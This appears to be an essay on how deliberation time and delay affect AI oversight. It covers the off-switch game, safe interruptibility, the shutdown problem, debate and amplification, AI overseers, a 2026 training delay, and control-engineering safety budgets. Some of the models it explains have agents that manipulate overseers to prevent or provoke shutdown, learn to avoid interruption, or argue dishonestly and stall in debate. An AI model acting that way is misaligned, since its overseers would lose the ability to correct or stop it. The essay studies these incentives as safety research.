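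Now suppose the robot's belief has mean −0.5, so it expects the action to do harm. In the original game it should still ask. But if stopping after the wait is worth −1, asking is worth −0.30, and the robot should stop at once without asking. A lorry is in this position if it can pull over now but will be in a narrow tunnel by the time its operator replies.

### Humans who make mistakes or lack information

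The main theorem needs a rational human. As an exception, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an autonomous car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone, and remark that it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. To cover less extreme cases, they model a person who decides correctly when much is at stake and often errs when little is. For a normal belief with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that

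Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C),

where π is the probability that she allows the action, π′ is the rate at which this probability rises with the action's value, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the switch went off at random, as if struck by lightning. The first is what it gains because her decisions follow the action's value. The robot therefore has most reason to defer when it is uncertain and her judgement is good.

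Later analyses keep this trade-off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the problem as a game in which the robot doesn't know what kind of human it faces. A robot that is too sure of what the human wants and knows she is irrational has less incentive to let her switch it off. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that the irrational human in that model deliberately picks the worse option, which few people do. In their own version, the human makes random errors and the robot learns her preferences from examples of her choices. They name time pressure as one cause of such errors, as when a chess player short of time picks a move at random. But in their model the size of the errors is fixed, however long she has to decide.

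The example can be extended to a human who judges more accurately when she takes longer. Suppose she judges U with the same kind of error as before, normally distributed with standard deviation s. The incentive to defer is 0.083 when s is 0, 0.054 when s is 0.5, and −0.020 when s is 1. Suppose also that s is 0 if she takes ten seconds, 0.5 if she takes three, and 1 if she takes one, and that each second of waiting reduces the incentive by 0.01. The net incentives are then −0.017, 0.024 and −0.030. Deferring is worthwhile only when she takes three seconds, because ten seconds is too long to wait and a one-second judgment is too unreliable. These figures are invented, and actual response times and error rates can come only from experiments on real overseers.

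Even a rational human may lack information that the robot has. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a human wants to delete some files. She knows which of two versions of an operating system her computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the deletion code works on. If the assistant always waits for her decision, she has to decide using only what she knows. A policy under which the assistant sometimes acts without asking has a higher expected payoff, 1.75. If they had time to share their information, she would know everything relevant and waiting could no longer do worse. A deadline that interrupts this exchange can therefore make waiting the worse policy again.

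### When the human would not look

*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to an agent that moves through many states and learns when to ask. The off-switch game is the special case in which every request triggers oversight and the overseer can only permit the action or shut the agent down. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) builds on *The Oversight Game* and adds an explicit penalty for asking.

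Tong's main example is a warehouse robot that proposes to take an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator can't see from the floor. The retrieval is worth 430 to her if the rack is sound and −840 if it isn't. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so the retrieval looks worth 49 on average, and she would approve it if the robot asked. Since asking carries a penalty of 100 and wouldn't change her decision, the robot doesn't ask, and the load falls.

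If the robot and the operator both treated a request as a warning, she would stop the robot. The robot also has to allow for a 50% chance that she is a kind of operator who would not benefit from stopping it. The expected gain from this arrangement is therefore 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96, where 100 is the penalty for asking. Tong doesn't interpret this as a penalty for delay, but the formula allows it. The gain disappears when the penalty reaches 420, so if each second of standing in the aisle added 50, the operator would have a little over eight seconds to respond.

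Over repeated rounds, the operator can learn to take the robot's requests seriously, but her response lags by one round. This is tolerable in Tong's model because the physical situation doesn't carry over between rounds. In a real warehouse, a toppled rack is still on the floor in the next round. Tong left out such lasting effects to get exact results, and names them as the main open problem.

### Asking a mentor when some mistakes are irreversible

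The off-switch game is about one decision. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider an agent that makes a long series of decisions, any of which might cause irreparable harm. At each of T time steps:

1. The agent observes a situation x.
2. It either takes an action or asks a mentor.
3. If it asks, the mentor reveals what it would do in x, and the agent receives the payoff of that action in x.

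Each step's payoff is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of getting through all T steps without one. The agent's regret is the mentor's probability of getting through all T steps minus the agent's. The agent never sees the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers. Plaut and colleagues assume that using the right action for x′ in situation x lowers the payoff by at most L times the distance between x and x′. This assumption, which they call local generalisation, lets the agent apply an answer to similar situations.

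Their negative theorem concerns agents that become self-sufficient, meaning that the share of steps on which they ask the mentor goes to zero. For any such agent, there is a worst case in which regret approaches 1 as T grows, so the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor is certain to avoid. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and knowing which one doesn't help in the other sections. Because the agent asks so rarely, it has to guess in most of them.

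The danger accumulates over many steps. For example, with a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and L = 1, at least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them. Each wrong action carries a risk of at most one in 20,000, but the agent takes hundreds of thousands of them, so its chance of getting through all million steps is less than one in 50,000.

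The positive theorem also assumes that the agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and that this class is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are never catastrophic. The agent follows a standard learning algorithm and occasionally asks the mentor for help at random. It also asks whenever its situation is too far from any in which the mentor has recommended the action it is about to take. Both its regret and the share of steps on which it asks go to zero as T grows. Plaut and colleagues conclude that a learnable problem remains learnable when mistakes can be catastrophic, provided that the agent can ask for help.

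The assumption about time is in the third step of the procedure. The mentor's answer and the payoff of acting on it both come in the same time step as the agent's question, so the agent never has to wait for an answer in a dangerous situation. This assumption is hardest to accept for one of the applications that Plaut and colleagues suggest, a robotic vehicle with a human driver who can take over in emergencies.

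The following calculation, which is not in their paper, adds a delay to their model. Suppose the agent has a 0.999 chance of surviving each step of waiting, each question takes ten steps, and the agent asks 100 questions. Its chance of surviving all 1,000 steps of waiting is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, however good the mentor's answers are. Raising this to 99% would require a 0.99999 chance of surviving each step.

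The condition becomes stricter over longer periods, because the guarantee allows the total number of questions to keep growing even though the share of steps with questions goes to zero. If one number is enough to describe a situation, the proved limit on questions over T steps grows roughly as T to the power 5/6. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, that is about 100,000 questions in a million steps, or about 720,000 if describing a situation takes ten numbers. If the total does grow without limit, any fixed risk per question, however small, eventually makes catastrophe almost certain. The theorem therefore holds only if the agent has a nearly harmless way to wait, such as handing over to a verified fallback controller of the kind control engineers use.

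Delay also means that the mentor's answer may be out of date. If the situation moves from x to y while the mentor is thinking, the model's assumption of local generalisation limits the loss from using the old answer to L times the distance between x and y. With L = 1 and a shift of 0.0001 per question, 100 stale answers add at most about one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. In fast traffic, a few seconds can change the situation so much that the limit is too large to be useful.

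The definition of regret also leaves out some of the harm from delay. It compares the agent with a mentor who faces the same sequence of situations. If a slow agent drifts into a situation from which nobody could recover, the mentor does equally badly there, so the agent's regret doesn't rise. Plaut and colleagues leave open the case in which an agent has only one attempt and its actions determine its later situations.

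### Safe interruptibility

The next results are about agents that someone else can interrupt. A learning agent may learn to prevent or provoke interruptions if it treats them as part of its task. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, states the aim as building agents that "neither seek nor avoid interruptions".

Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that gets more reward for carrying in boxes from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The robot gets no reward for those trips and may learn to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to discourage it from going out.

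In Orseau and Armstrong's formal model, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy with another, such as one that stops all movement. An agent is safely interruptible if it still learns, in the long run, to act as if no interruption will ever happen again. Whether it does depends on its learning algorithm. Suppose one activity gives a reward of 1 per step but a human often interrupts it, while another gives 0.9 and she never interrupts it. If each future step counts half as much as the one before, the activities are worth 2 and 1.8 without interruptions. If she interrupts the first activity at least half the time, its value falls below 1.75. Sarsa, a learning algorithm that evaluates the actions the agent actually takes, includes the effect of interruptions and can learn to prefer the second activity. Q-learning evaluates the best available next action whether or not the agent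 takes it, so it still learns to prefer the first. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

The replacement takes effect in the same time step as the decision to interrupt. A delay does little damage to the theorem, because the general definition allows the rule that triggers interruptions to be any function of the agent's history. A button that takes effect ten steps late is one such rule, so the agent still learns not to resist it. But the delay removes the practical benefit, because an agent that stops ten steps late may already have gone over the cliff.

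The theorem also holds for any interruption policy, including a harmful one, so it doesn't assume or show that stopping is safe. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa require that the agent can get from every state to every other state, so they don't cover irreversible accidents. The guarantee holds only in the limit of long experience.

The agent must also sometimes ignore the button, since it might otherwise never explore the situations in which people interrupt it. The probability that it obeys must therefore approach 1 gradually. For the most general agent in the paper, this probability is 1 − 1/log(t + 1) at step t, so the agent ignores about 14% of signals at step 1,000 and about 7% at step one million. If the operator keeps pressing, the chance that the agent ignores the button two steps in a row is by then about 0.5%, but each repetition takes time. For Q-learning, the designer can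 make the share of ignored signals much smaller from the start, but the agent then explores more slowly.

Orseau and Armstrong raise the question of scheduled interruptions. An agent that knows it will be interrupted at two in the morning should arrange its work so that stopping then does little damage. They leave this problem for future research and expect that it may need a completely different solution.

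### The shutdown problem

An AI system is corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies a simple case in which the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The paper looks for a utility function that makes the agent shut down if the programmers press the button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. The agent should also build only successors that obey the button, and should otherwise pursue its normal task.

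Soares and colleagues prove that rewarding the agent for its task if nobody presses the button, and for shutting down if somebody does, fails if the reward for shutting down is too low or too high. Suppose the task is worth 10 and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. By giving up 1 unit of task value, the agent can manipulate them so that this probability falls to 0.1 or rises to 0.9. The agent then gains by making a press less likely if shutting down is worth less than 7.75, and by making one more likely, perhaps by doing something alarming, if shutting down is worth more than 10.25. The acceptable range narrows as the manipulation takes up less task value, and if it takes up none, only a shutdown reward of exactly 10 works.

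In this model, the shutdown button can be pressed at only one moment, and the agent always has a shutdown action available immediately afterwards. In a changing environment, the value of the task changes constantly. If it drops from 10 to 5 while the reward for shutting down stays at 10, the agent in the illustration can expect 7.5 by behaving normally and 9.4 by provoking a shutdown. The designer therefore has to keep rebalancing the two rewards. Armstrong's utility indifference method, which Soares and colleagues discuss, makes this adjustment, but it relies on the agent's current estimate of what it would otherwise have achieved, which takes time to compute.

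Soares and colleagues also assume that someone has specified what a safe shutdown is. They call this unrealistic in a footnote and describe the specification as a difficult problem of its own.

### An agent that always waits

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces the single reward with five rewards, which are, in order of priority, for deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that a gain in task reward can never outweigh a failure to defer. Nayebi proves that in a single round, the best policy for such an agent is to propose its action and wait for approval, whatever it observes. Unlike in the off-switch game, this holds even if the human often makes mistakes, because the agent is rewarded for the waiting itself.

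Adding a penalty for delay doesn't reverse this theorem either, as long as the penalty only reduces task reward. For the same reason, the theorem can require the wrong action in an emergency. The agent scores +1 for waiting, −1 for acting alone and −1 for switching itself off. Suppose that a vehicle has one second left to brake and its overseer needs two seconds to reply. Under the policy that Nayebi proves optimal, the agent asks for permission to brake, and the vehicle crashes before the reply arrives. The overseer could avoid this by approving emergency braking in advance, but the theorem would then no longer cover the braking itself, and someone would have to show separately that the approved manoeuvre is safe.

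The problem can't arise within the model, because the human replies in the same round as the agent asks, and the state changes only when an action takes effect. Nayebi's version with many rounds includes a gradual loss of human control and allows a late shutdown to be worth less than an early one. But the human loses control as the agent acts, not while the human is thinking.

An agent can defer to a human and still do harm. In Nayebi's example, the action is worth −2, switching off is worth −1, and the human always approves the action. To prove that people benefit overall, Nayebi adds two conditions. *Vigilance* requires the human to switch the agent off whenever the evidence favours doing so, and *Caution* requires that switching off at the start does no harm on average. An overseer who runs out of time is no longer vigilant, and a system already in motion may not satisfy Caution.

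The proof for many rounds also limits how far ahead the agent may look. Increasing the weight on deference is enough only if a reward in the next round counts for less than half as much as one now. A reward ten rounds away then counts for less than a thousandth as much as one now. If a round lasts a tenth of a second, the agent gives almost no weight to anything more than a second away. Nayebi proposes capping the rewards so that the agent can look further ahead.

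If the agent has learned its rewards imperfectly, the theorem limits the probability that it acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. This limit is proportional to the error, but it also includes a multiplier that grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With a discount factor of 0.3 per round, the multiplier is 1 for one round and about 73,000 for ten. A faster environment fits more rounds into each minute, so the same error makes the guarantee useless sooner.

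### What the models were meant to show

Defenders can reply that these models were never meant to address timing. Soares and colleagues don't expect anyone to attach their shutdown buttons to real agents, and write that they chose the problem because it offers "a small, formalized model" of corrigibility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their game an abstract stand-in for more complex situations, including long interactions, and list sequential decisions as future work. If an agent would disable its off switch even in a world that waits, the overseer's speed hardly matters, so it makes sense to study the incentive separately from timing.

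This reply works well for safe interruptibility, where the agent's incentive can be analyzed separately from the timing. It works less well for the off-switch game, where the agent defers only because the human's answer is worth having. Delay reduces that value, so we can't determine the agent's incentive in this model without knowing how long the answer takes. Nayebi's claims are also more practical, since the paper offers an implementable framework for "today's LLM assistants and future autonomous systems". The assumption that nothing changes during the wait is nearly true for an assistant waiting to edit a document, because the document will usually be the same when the user comes back, but not for a vehicle or a system that defends a network.

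## Oversight schemes built on long deliberation

In the theorems about deferral, the overseer can usually tell whether an action is good. For hard tasks she often can't, because nobody can read a million lines of code in an afternoon and judge whether they are safe. Researchers have therefore proposed giving her AI assistants that argue with each other, split the question into easier parts or predict what she would conclude. These methods take time, and most of the theory measures how much work the overseer does rather than how long her verdict takes.

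### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI systems compete to convince a human judge:

1. Both debaters receive a question or a proposed action.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. The judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
4. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and both improve by playing the game many times.

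Debate rests on the hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending one, which would make honesty the winning strategy. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One debater writes the code and the other claims that one function returns the wrong value. They trace the function step by step until they disagree only about which version of a library the live system uses. The judge can check that quickly without understanding the rest of the code.

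In an early experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters competed to convince it. Irving and colleagues also drew an analogy with complexity theory. On her own, a judge with limited computing time can settle only questions in NP, those with a short proof that she can check. With two perfect debaters, she can settle any question in PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited time to compute.

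### What the efficiency theorems count

Later theorems also limit how much computing the debaters need. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that an honest debater can win with about as much computing as it takes to solve the problem, and that a fixed number of human judgements is enough. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form a person could check. For the program change, this means documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

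Debaters can avoid writing everything out by examining one disputed part at a time, but a dishonest debater can exploit this. Suppose a quick test shows that a large number is composite, but the dishonest debater claims it is prime. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. One of these claims is false, but finding it may take more computing than anyone has. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

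In prover-estimator debate, the prover splits its answer into a few subclaims, and its opponent, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that subclaim. After a set number of rounds, a human judges the last claim. The estimator no longer has to find the false claim, because it can spread its doubt over all the subclaims, and the prover gains little unless it can show where that doubt is misplaced.

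The method needs arguments that don't depend on any single fragile step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if an error probability of at most ε in each subclaim leads to one of at most ρε in the conclusion. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most of them do has a ρ of 4. The first version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which made its main theorem false, but the July 2026 version corrects it. For a fixed margin for error, the proved limit on the debaters' computing contains the factor ρ²⁽ᵈ⁺¹⁾, where d is the depth of the debate. With a ρ of 4, each extra level therefore multiplies the limit by at least 16.

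Debate can require very little effort from the human judge. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of a debate she has to read. One debater writes down the result of every step of a calculation, the other picks one step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a calculation of about a million steps, she reads 23 bits, of which 20 identify the step and three are the values she needs to check it.

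But the count leaves out the length of the transcript. At a hundred results per second, the debater in this example would write for almost three hours before the judge read the 23 bits. Some calculations allow a quicker debate. If the million steps form only twenty layers, each using the results of the one before, the debaters can take turns pointing from a disputed result to one of its inputs. After twenty moves, they reach something the judge can check. They still need to know the results but don't have to write them all down.

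The theory also treats a human judgement as a single step of computation. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses the same kind of model and aims to use few judgements. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) replaces the two debaters with a single system that proves its answer to the judge. Using one fewer judgement could save minutes in practice, but a theorem about the number of steps doesn't show this.

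These debates are contract algorithms, since the participants must know the number of rounds in advance. In prover-estimator debate, the largest reward comes in the last round, the only one that uses human judgement. If a deadline cuts off that round, nobody has checked any claim in the debate against human judgement. Running a series of longer and longer debates, as in the doubling method, would help only partly, because a short debate can't settle a question that needs many rounds.

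### Holding a debate before each action

An oversight scheme can make the agent wait for a debate before every action. It can instead use debates during training to teach a policy that later acts without them. Or it can have the agent try to do what a judge would approve after long thought, even though the judge never does that thinking.

Waiting for a debate fails when the situation changes before the debate ends. Suppose a security program proposes to disconnect a server that an attacker may have entered. A debate with ten two-second statements and thirty seconds for a human judge takes fifty seconds. If the attack reaches another machine every ten seconds, it will have reached five more by the time the judge rules, and the verdict will be about a state of the network that has since changed. A dishonest debater might also benefit from stalling if it prefers the default action to the likely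 verdict. The theorems leave out stalling because they assume every debate runs to the end.

One reply is to shorten the debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debates with AI judges on code and logic problems that a program can check. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and a single independent critique brought most of the benefit. In the server example, one answer and one critique would cut the total to 34 seconds. Most of that is the judge's thinking time, which a shorter debate can't reduce.

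As with emergency braking, people can also approve a general rule ahead of time, such as disconnecting any server that shows certain signs of attack. This is the better reply for emergencies people can foresee, but the verdict covers only the situations the debaters had in mind.

Proponents of debate can also answer that they mostly don't intend it for moment-to-moment decisions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe its goal as an accurate training signal for questions too hard for people to judge directly.

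### Moving the deliberation into training

During training, a judge can spend a day evaluating a recorded situation that lasted half a second, and the agent can learn from her verdict to act correctly in half a second the next time.

Iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in 2018, makes this transfer explicit. It resembles factored cognition, in which, as *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) explains, a person splits a difficult task into parts that each take a manageable time. Amplification repeats a cycle:

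1. A person splits a hard question into parts, gives them to copies of the current AI model and combines the answers.
2. The model learns to produce the combined answer directly. This step is called distillation.
3. The person starts again with the improved model as an assistant and takes on harder questions.

In a hypothetical case where every question has ten parts and the splitting goes five levels deep, the full process would contain 111,111 small consultations. At fifteen minutes each, they would take one person about fourteen working years. A model that had learned the process perfectly would give the same answer in seconds.

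A fast model may not learn to reproduce the verdicts of slow deliberation perfectly. In Russell and Subramanian's terms, a slow verdict is computable, but producing it in half a second may not be feasible on the agent's machine.

The guarantees for debate are also averages over the questions used in training. Under the conditions of the prover-estimator theorem, the trained system answers correctly with a probability of more than 1 − 5ε on questions from the training distribution. If ε is 0.002, up to 1% of its answers can be wrong. If icy roads make up 1% of the training questions, a driving agent could be wrong about every icy road and still meet the guarantee. In a winter when 20% of its decisions concern icy roads, it would then be wrong in 20% of its decisions. The theorem sets no limit on errors in situations that never came up in training. Delay can create such situations, since a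 slow agent gets into positions that a prompt one avoids.

The best defence of these schemes is that every learned policy has to guess in situations its training didn't cover, and carefully considered verdicts at least give it better examples to learn from. Developers can also narrow the gaps in training by collecting rare emergencies, simulating more of them and letting the judges take as long as they like. But an agent that has stopped consulting anyone still has to guess in the gaps that remain, and Plaut and colleagues' negative theorem covers this situation.

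### Predicting what a judge would approve

Christiano's approval-directed agent (2014) estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action if she considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, it doesn't wait for her reply, so she doesn't need to be available when it acts. She needs to rate only enough cases for the agent to learn to predict her ratings.

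An agent may have only a tenth of a second to predict what a person would conclude after a week of deliberation, and it will tend to choose actions that it overrates. Suppose that ten actions are equally good and the agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point. The action that looks best is then overrated by about 1.5 points on average, or about 3.2 points if there are a thousand actions. Considering more options normally helps an agent, but here it also gives the agent more chances to pick one that only looks acceptable.

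Christiano's defence is that such errors do limited damage. An agent that misjudges a manoeuvre performs it badly, but it has no long-term goal that would make it resist correction, and it can easily predict that its overseer would disapprove of it disabling its off switch. The agent can also apply the same standard to its own thinking by asking whether the overseer would approve of another second of planning. In many emergencies the answer is obvious even if the ideal manoeuvre isn't. For example, a passenger wouldn't need a week of deliberation to approve of braking for a child. The defence is weaker for unfamiliar dilemmas with irreversible outcomes, because a later correction comes too late and the proposal sets no limit on the prediction error.

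### Fast AI systems as overseers

If the human judge is the slowest part of the process, a designer can replace her with another AI system. An AI overseer might check every action and give each verdict in a tenth of a second, which no person could do. The server in the earlier example could then receive a critique and a verdict before the attack spread further.

The safety this adds depends on how many harmful proposals the overseer misses. An agent that makes ten decisions a second makes 864,000 a day. If it proposes something harmful once in a thousand decisions and the overseer misses one in a hundred of those proposals, about nine a day get through. An overseer that was trained the same way as the agent and shares its blind spots might miss half of them, letting 432 a day through. The overseer will also block some harmless actions. If it blocks one in a thousand, the default action takes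 effect more than 860 extra times a day, so the default has to be safe too.

These rates are invented, but experiments show that an AI judge doesn't automatically benefit from debate. In the code and logic tests, debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. Debate had no effect in two pairings where neither model was clearly better, and the judges in those pairings also checked far fewer claims once a critic had spoken. The difference between human and AI judges reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) matters here because a fast overseer is likely to be a small, weak model.

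Supporters of AI oversight can point out that people have time to examine the overseer before anyone relies on it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes an audit that tests whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. The overseer can also have a much narrower task than the agent, which makes it easier to test.

Later human checks on a running system are less reassuring. If nine harmful actions a day get through and a person reviews a hundred randomly chosen decisions a day, she will find a harmful one about once in a thousand days. By then, more than 8,000 will have taken effect. With fast oversight, people therefore have to rely instead on the tests they ran beforehand and on the assumption that the two systems don't fail together.

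### Deliberation by a whole society

A society also deliberates while its circumstances change. While people argue about what they value and how to settle their disagreements, companies and states compete for money, territory and military power. If AI speeds up this competition, the outcome may decide questions that people are still discussing.

Christiano has proposed decoupling deliberation from competition. One way is to pause competition until people have made up their minds, but rivals would find this very hard to agree on. He prefers to have AI systems compete on people's behalf, protecting them and preserving their influence, while people deliberate at a human pace. People would later tell the systems how to use whatever the systems had gained. This arrangement resembles the game-playing agent of Muppidi and colleagues, whose fast reflex policy keeps playing while a slower search runs.

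Decoupling deliberation from competition works only if the fast systems can act without the result of the slow deliberation. One reader objected that in a sufficiently strange situation, an owner may not know what she wants, and her AI system can't infer it. The system then has to ask her to deliberate during the competition, which decoupling was supposed to prevent. Rivals could also try to change what she wants by persuading her. Christiano considers persuasion a serious difficulty because people need to hear each other's arguments to deliberate well, and the same conversations allow manipulation.

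Slow negotiation can also undermine agreements between rivals. Two rivals who don't yet know which of them will be stronger have good reason to promise each other fair treatment. If their AI systems advance quickly while they negotiate slowly, the winner becomes obvious and the stronger side loses that reason. But a rushed agreement may not be the one they would have reached with more time. Christiano suggests a minimal early deal, such as a promise to settle the details later without considering who is winning.

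Wei Dai worries that people will commit themselves too soon, since someone might fall for a bad idea and tell a powerful AI system to make it permanent. Dai also doubts that people deliberate well when nothing forces them to. Good habits of reasoning may have spread because the societies that had them outcompeted others, and without that pressure, standards could drift like fashions. Dai guessed that bad deliberation could lose more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed a loss of about 10% from errors that the wisest people alive could avoid and another 10% from harder ones, but shared the concern about permanent commitments and was inclined to restrict some of them.

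Christiano had imagined people deliberating for a decade or more, but conceded that this might not be realistic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that by November 2026 Christiano thought AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and wanted a pause until alignment and security were much better.

### Six weeks of delay in 2026

Irving and Dario Amodei, the other two people who wrote the original debate paper, were also considering how to buy time that month. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defended a pause by a single company that would end if others didn't follow. Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, announced a delay.

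Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei explains that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. No incident prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would extend the delay if necessary.

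The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect with its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median delay of two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

The gap exists mainly because research and development continue. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) explain that this weakens limits on pretraining in general, because companies can keep improving their existing models through later training. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers this way. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) notes that this later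 stage is where models learn to write code and solve science problems. Researchers also keep finding better training methods, so a run that starts in January can use everything they discovered during the delay.

Anthropic also announced that, as an experiment, it will wait fourteen days after training each new frontier model before using it to research better ones. If this rule applied throughout a period of rapid AI progress, it would have a larger effect than the six-week delay, because the wait would recur with every model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how such a wait would affect when superintelligence arrives.

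| Measure | Milestone | Estimated postponement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks later | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

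All of these figures come from versions of one model and are very uncertain. They also measure something other than what Anthropic said it wanted. The company's security staff get six more weeks before there is a new model to protect, which may be enough to finish a task such as securing a data centre. But for people trying to work out how to control much more capable AI, the deadline is when those capabilities arrive, and that has moved by only two or three days.

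The policy disagreement follows from how long that work will take. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues for slowing down but considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants companies to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement.

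## Safety proofs from control engineering

An aircraft can't pause in the middle of a dive, so control engineers, who design the systems that steer such machines, have to assume that some command takes effect at every instant, even if deliberation is unfinished. Their safety proofs usually require a simple backup that can still take over, and a limit on how long the most capable part of the system may stay in control before the backup does so. The most capable part doesn't then have to be safe, fast or even working.

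### The safe set

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial on these methods, starts with the constraint set, which contains every state in which nothing bad is happening. A car heading for a wall is in this set until it hits the wall, even when it is two feet away at 100 miles per hour and can no longer avoid the crash.

The safe set is smaller than the constraint set because it contains only the states from which some available control keeps the system within its constraints indefinitely. States in the constraint set but outside the safe set are inevitable collision states.

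A set of states is control invariant if, from every state in it, some allowed control keeps the system inside the set. The safe set is the largest control-invariant part of the constraint set. Any smaller control-invariant part is enough for a proof, and engineers often use one because the largest is hard to compute for a complicated machine.

Although the definition covers all future time, checking it doesn't require simulating the future forever. It is enough to find a manoeuvre that ends somewhere the system can safely stay. A car can stop in a safe place, a fixed-wing aircraft can fly in circles, and a spacecraft can enter an orbit that keeps clear of other objects.

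### How long a vehicle can think

Suppose that a vehicle is travelling at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d, and that it can brake at a rate b. It needs a distance of v²/2b to stop. Its deliberation budget is the time left before the last moment at which braking still prevents a collision:

budget = (d − v²/2b)/v − r,

where r is the delay between the decision to brake and the moment the brakes take effect.

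A vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 18.75 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 60 metres ahead, the vehicle has 41.25 metres to spare, which it covers in 2.75 seconds. A reaction delay of half a second reduces the time left to deliberate to 2.25 seconds.

At 30 metres per second, the vehicle needs 75 metres to stop, but the obstacle is only 60 metres away, so the vehicle has no time to deliberate. If braking is its only option, it is already in an inevitable collision state. Even if it brakes fully at once, it will hit the obstacle at about 13 metres per second. Better reasoning can help only if another manoeuvre is available, such as swerving into an empty lane.

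| Speed (m/s) | Stopping distance (m) | Budget with no reaction delay (s) | Budget with a half-second delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.1 | 11.6 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| 15 | 18.75 | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| 20 | 33.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 24 | 48 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 30 | 75 | none | none |

The vehicle can also gain time to think by slowing down. Under full braking, its stopping distance shrinks at the same rate as its distance to the obstacle, so the spare 41.25 metres stay the same. If it slows from 15 metres per second to 5, braking takes about 1.7 seconds and the spare distance then lasts another 8.25 seconds. Leaving aside the reaction delay, it has almost ten seconds to think instead of 2.75. It can therefore brake before it knows whether it needs to, and speed up again if it finds a better option.

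The time budget also determines who or what can take part in the decision. An overseer who needs two seconds to reply is fast enough at 15 metres per second but too slow at 20. A language model that takes half a minute to reason could help only if the vehicle approached the obstacle at about 2 metres per second, a brisk walking pace.

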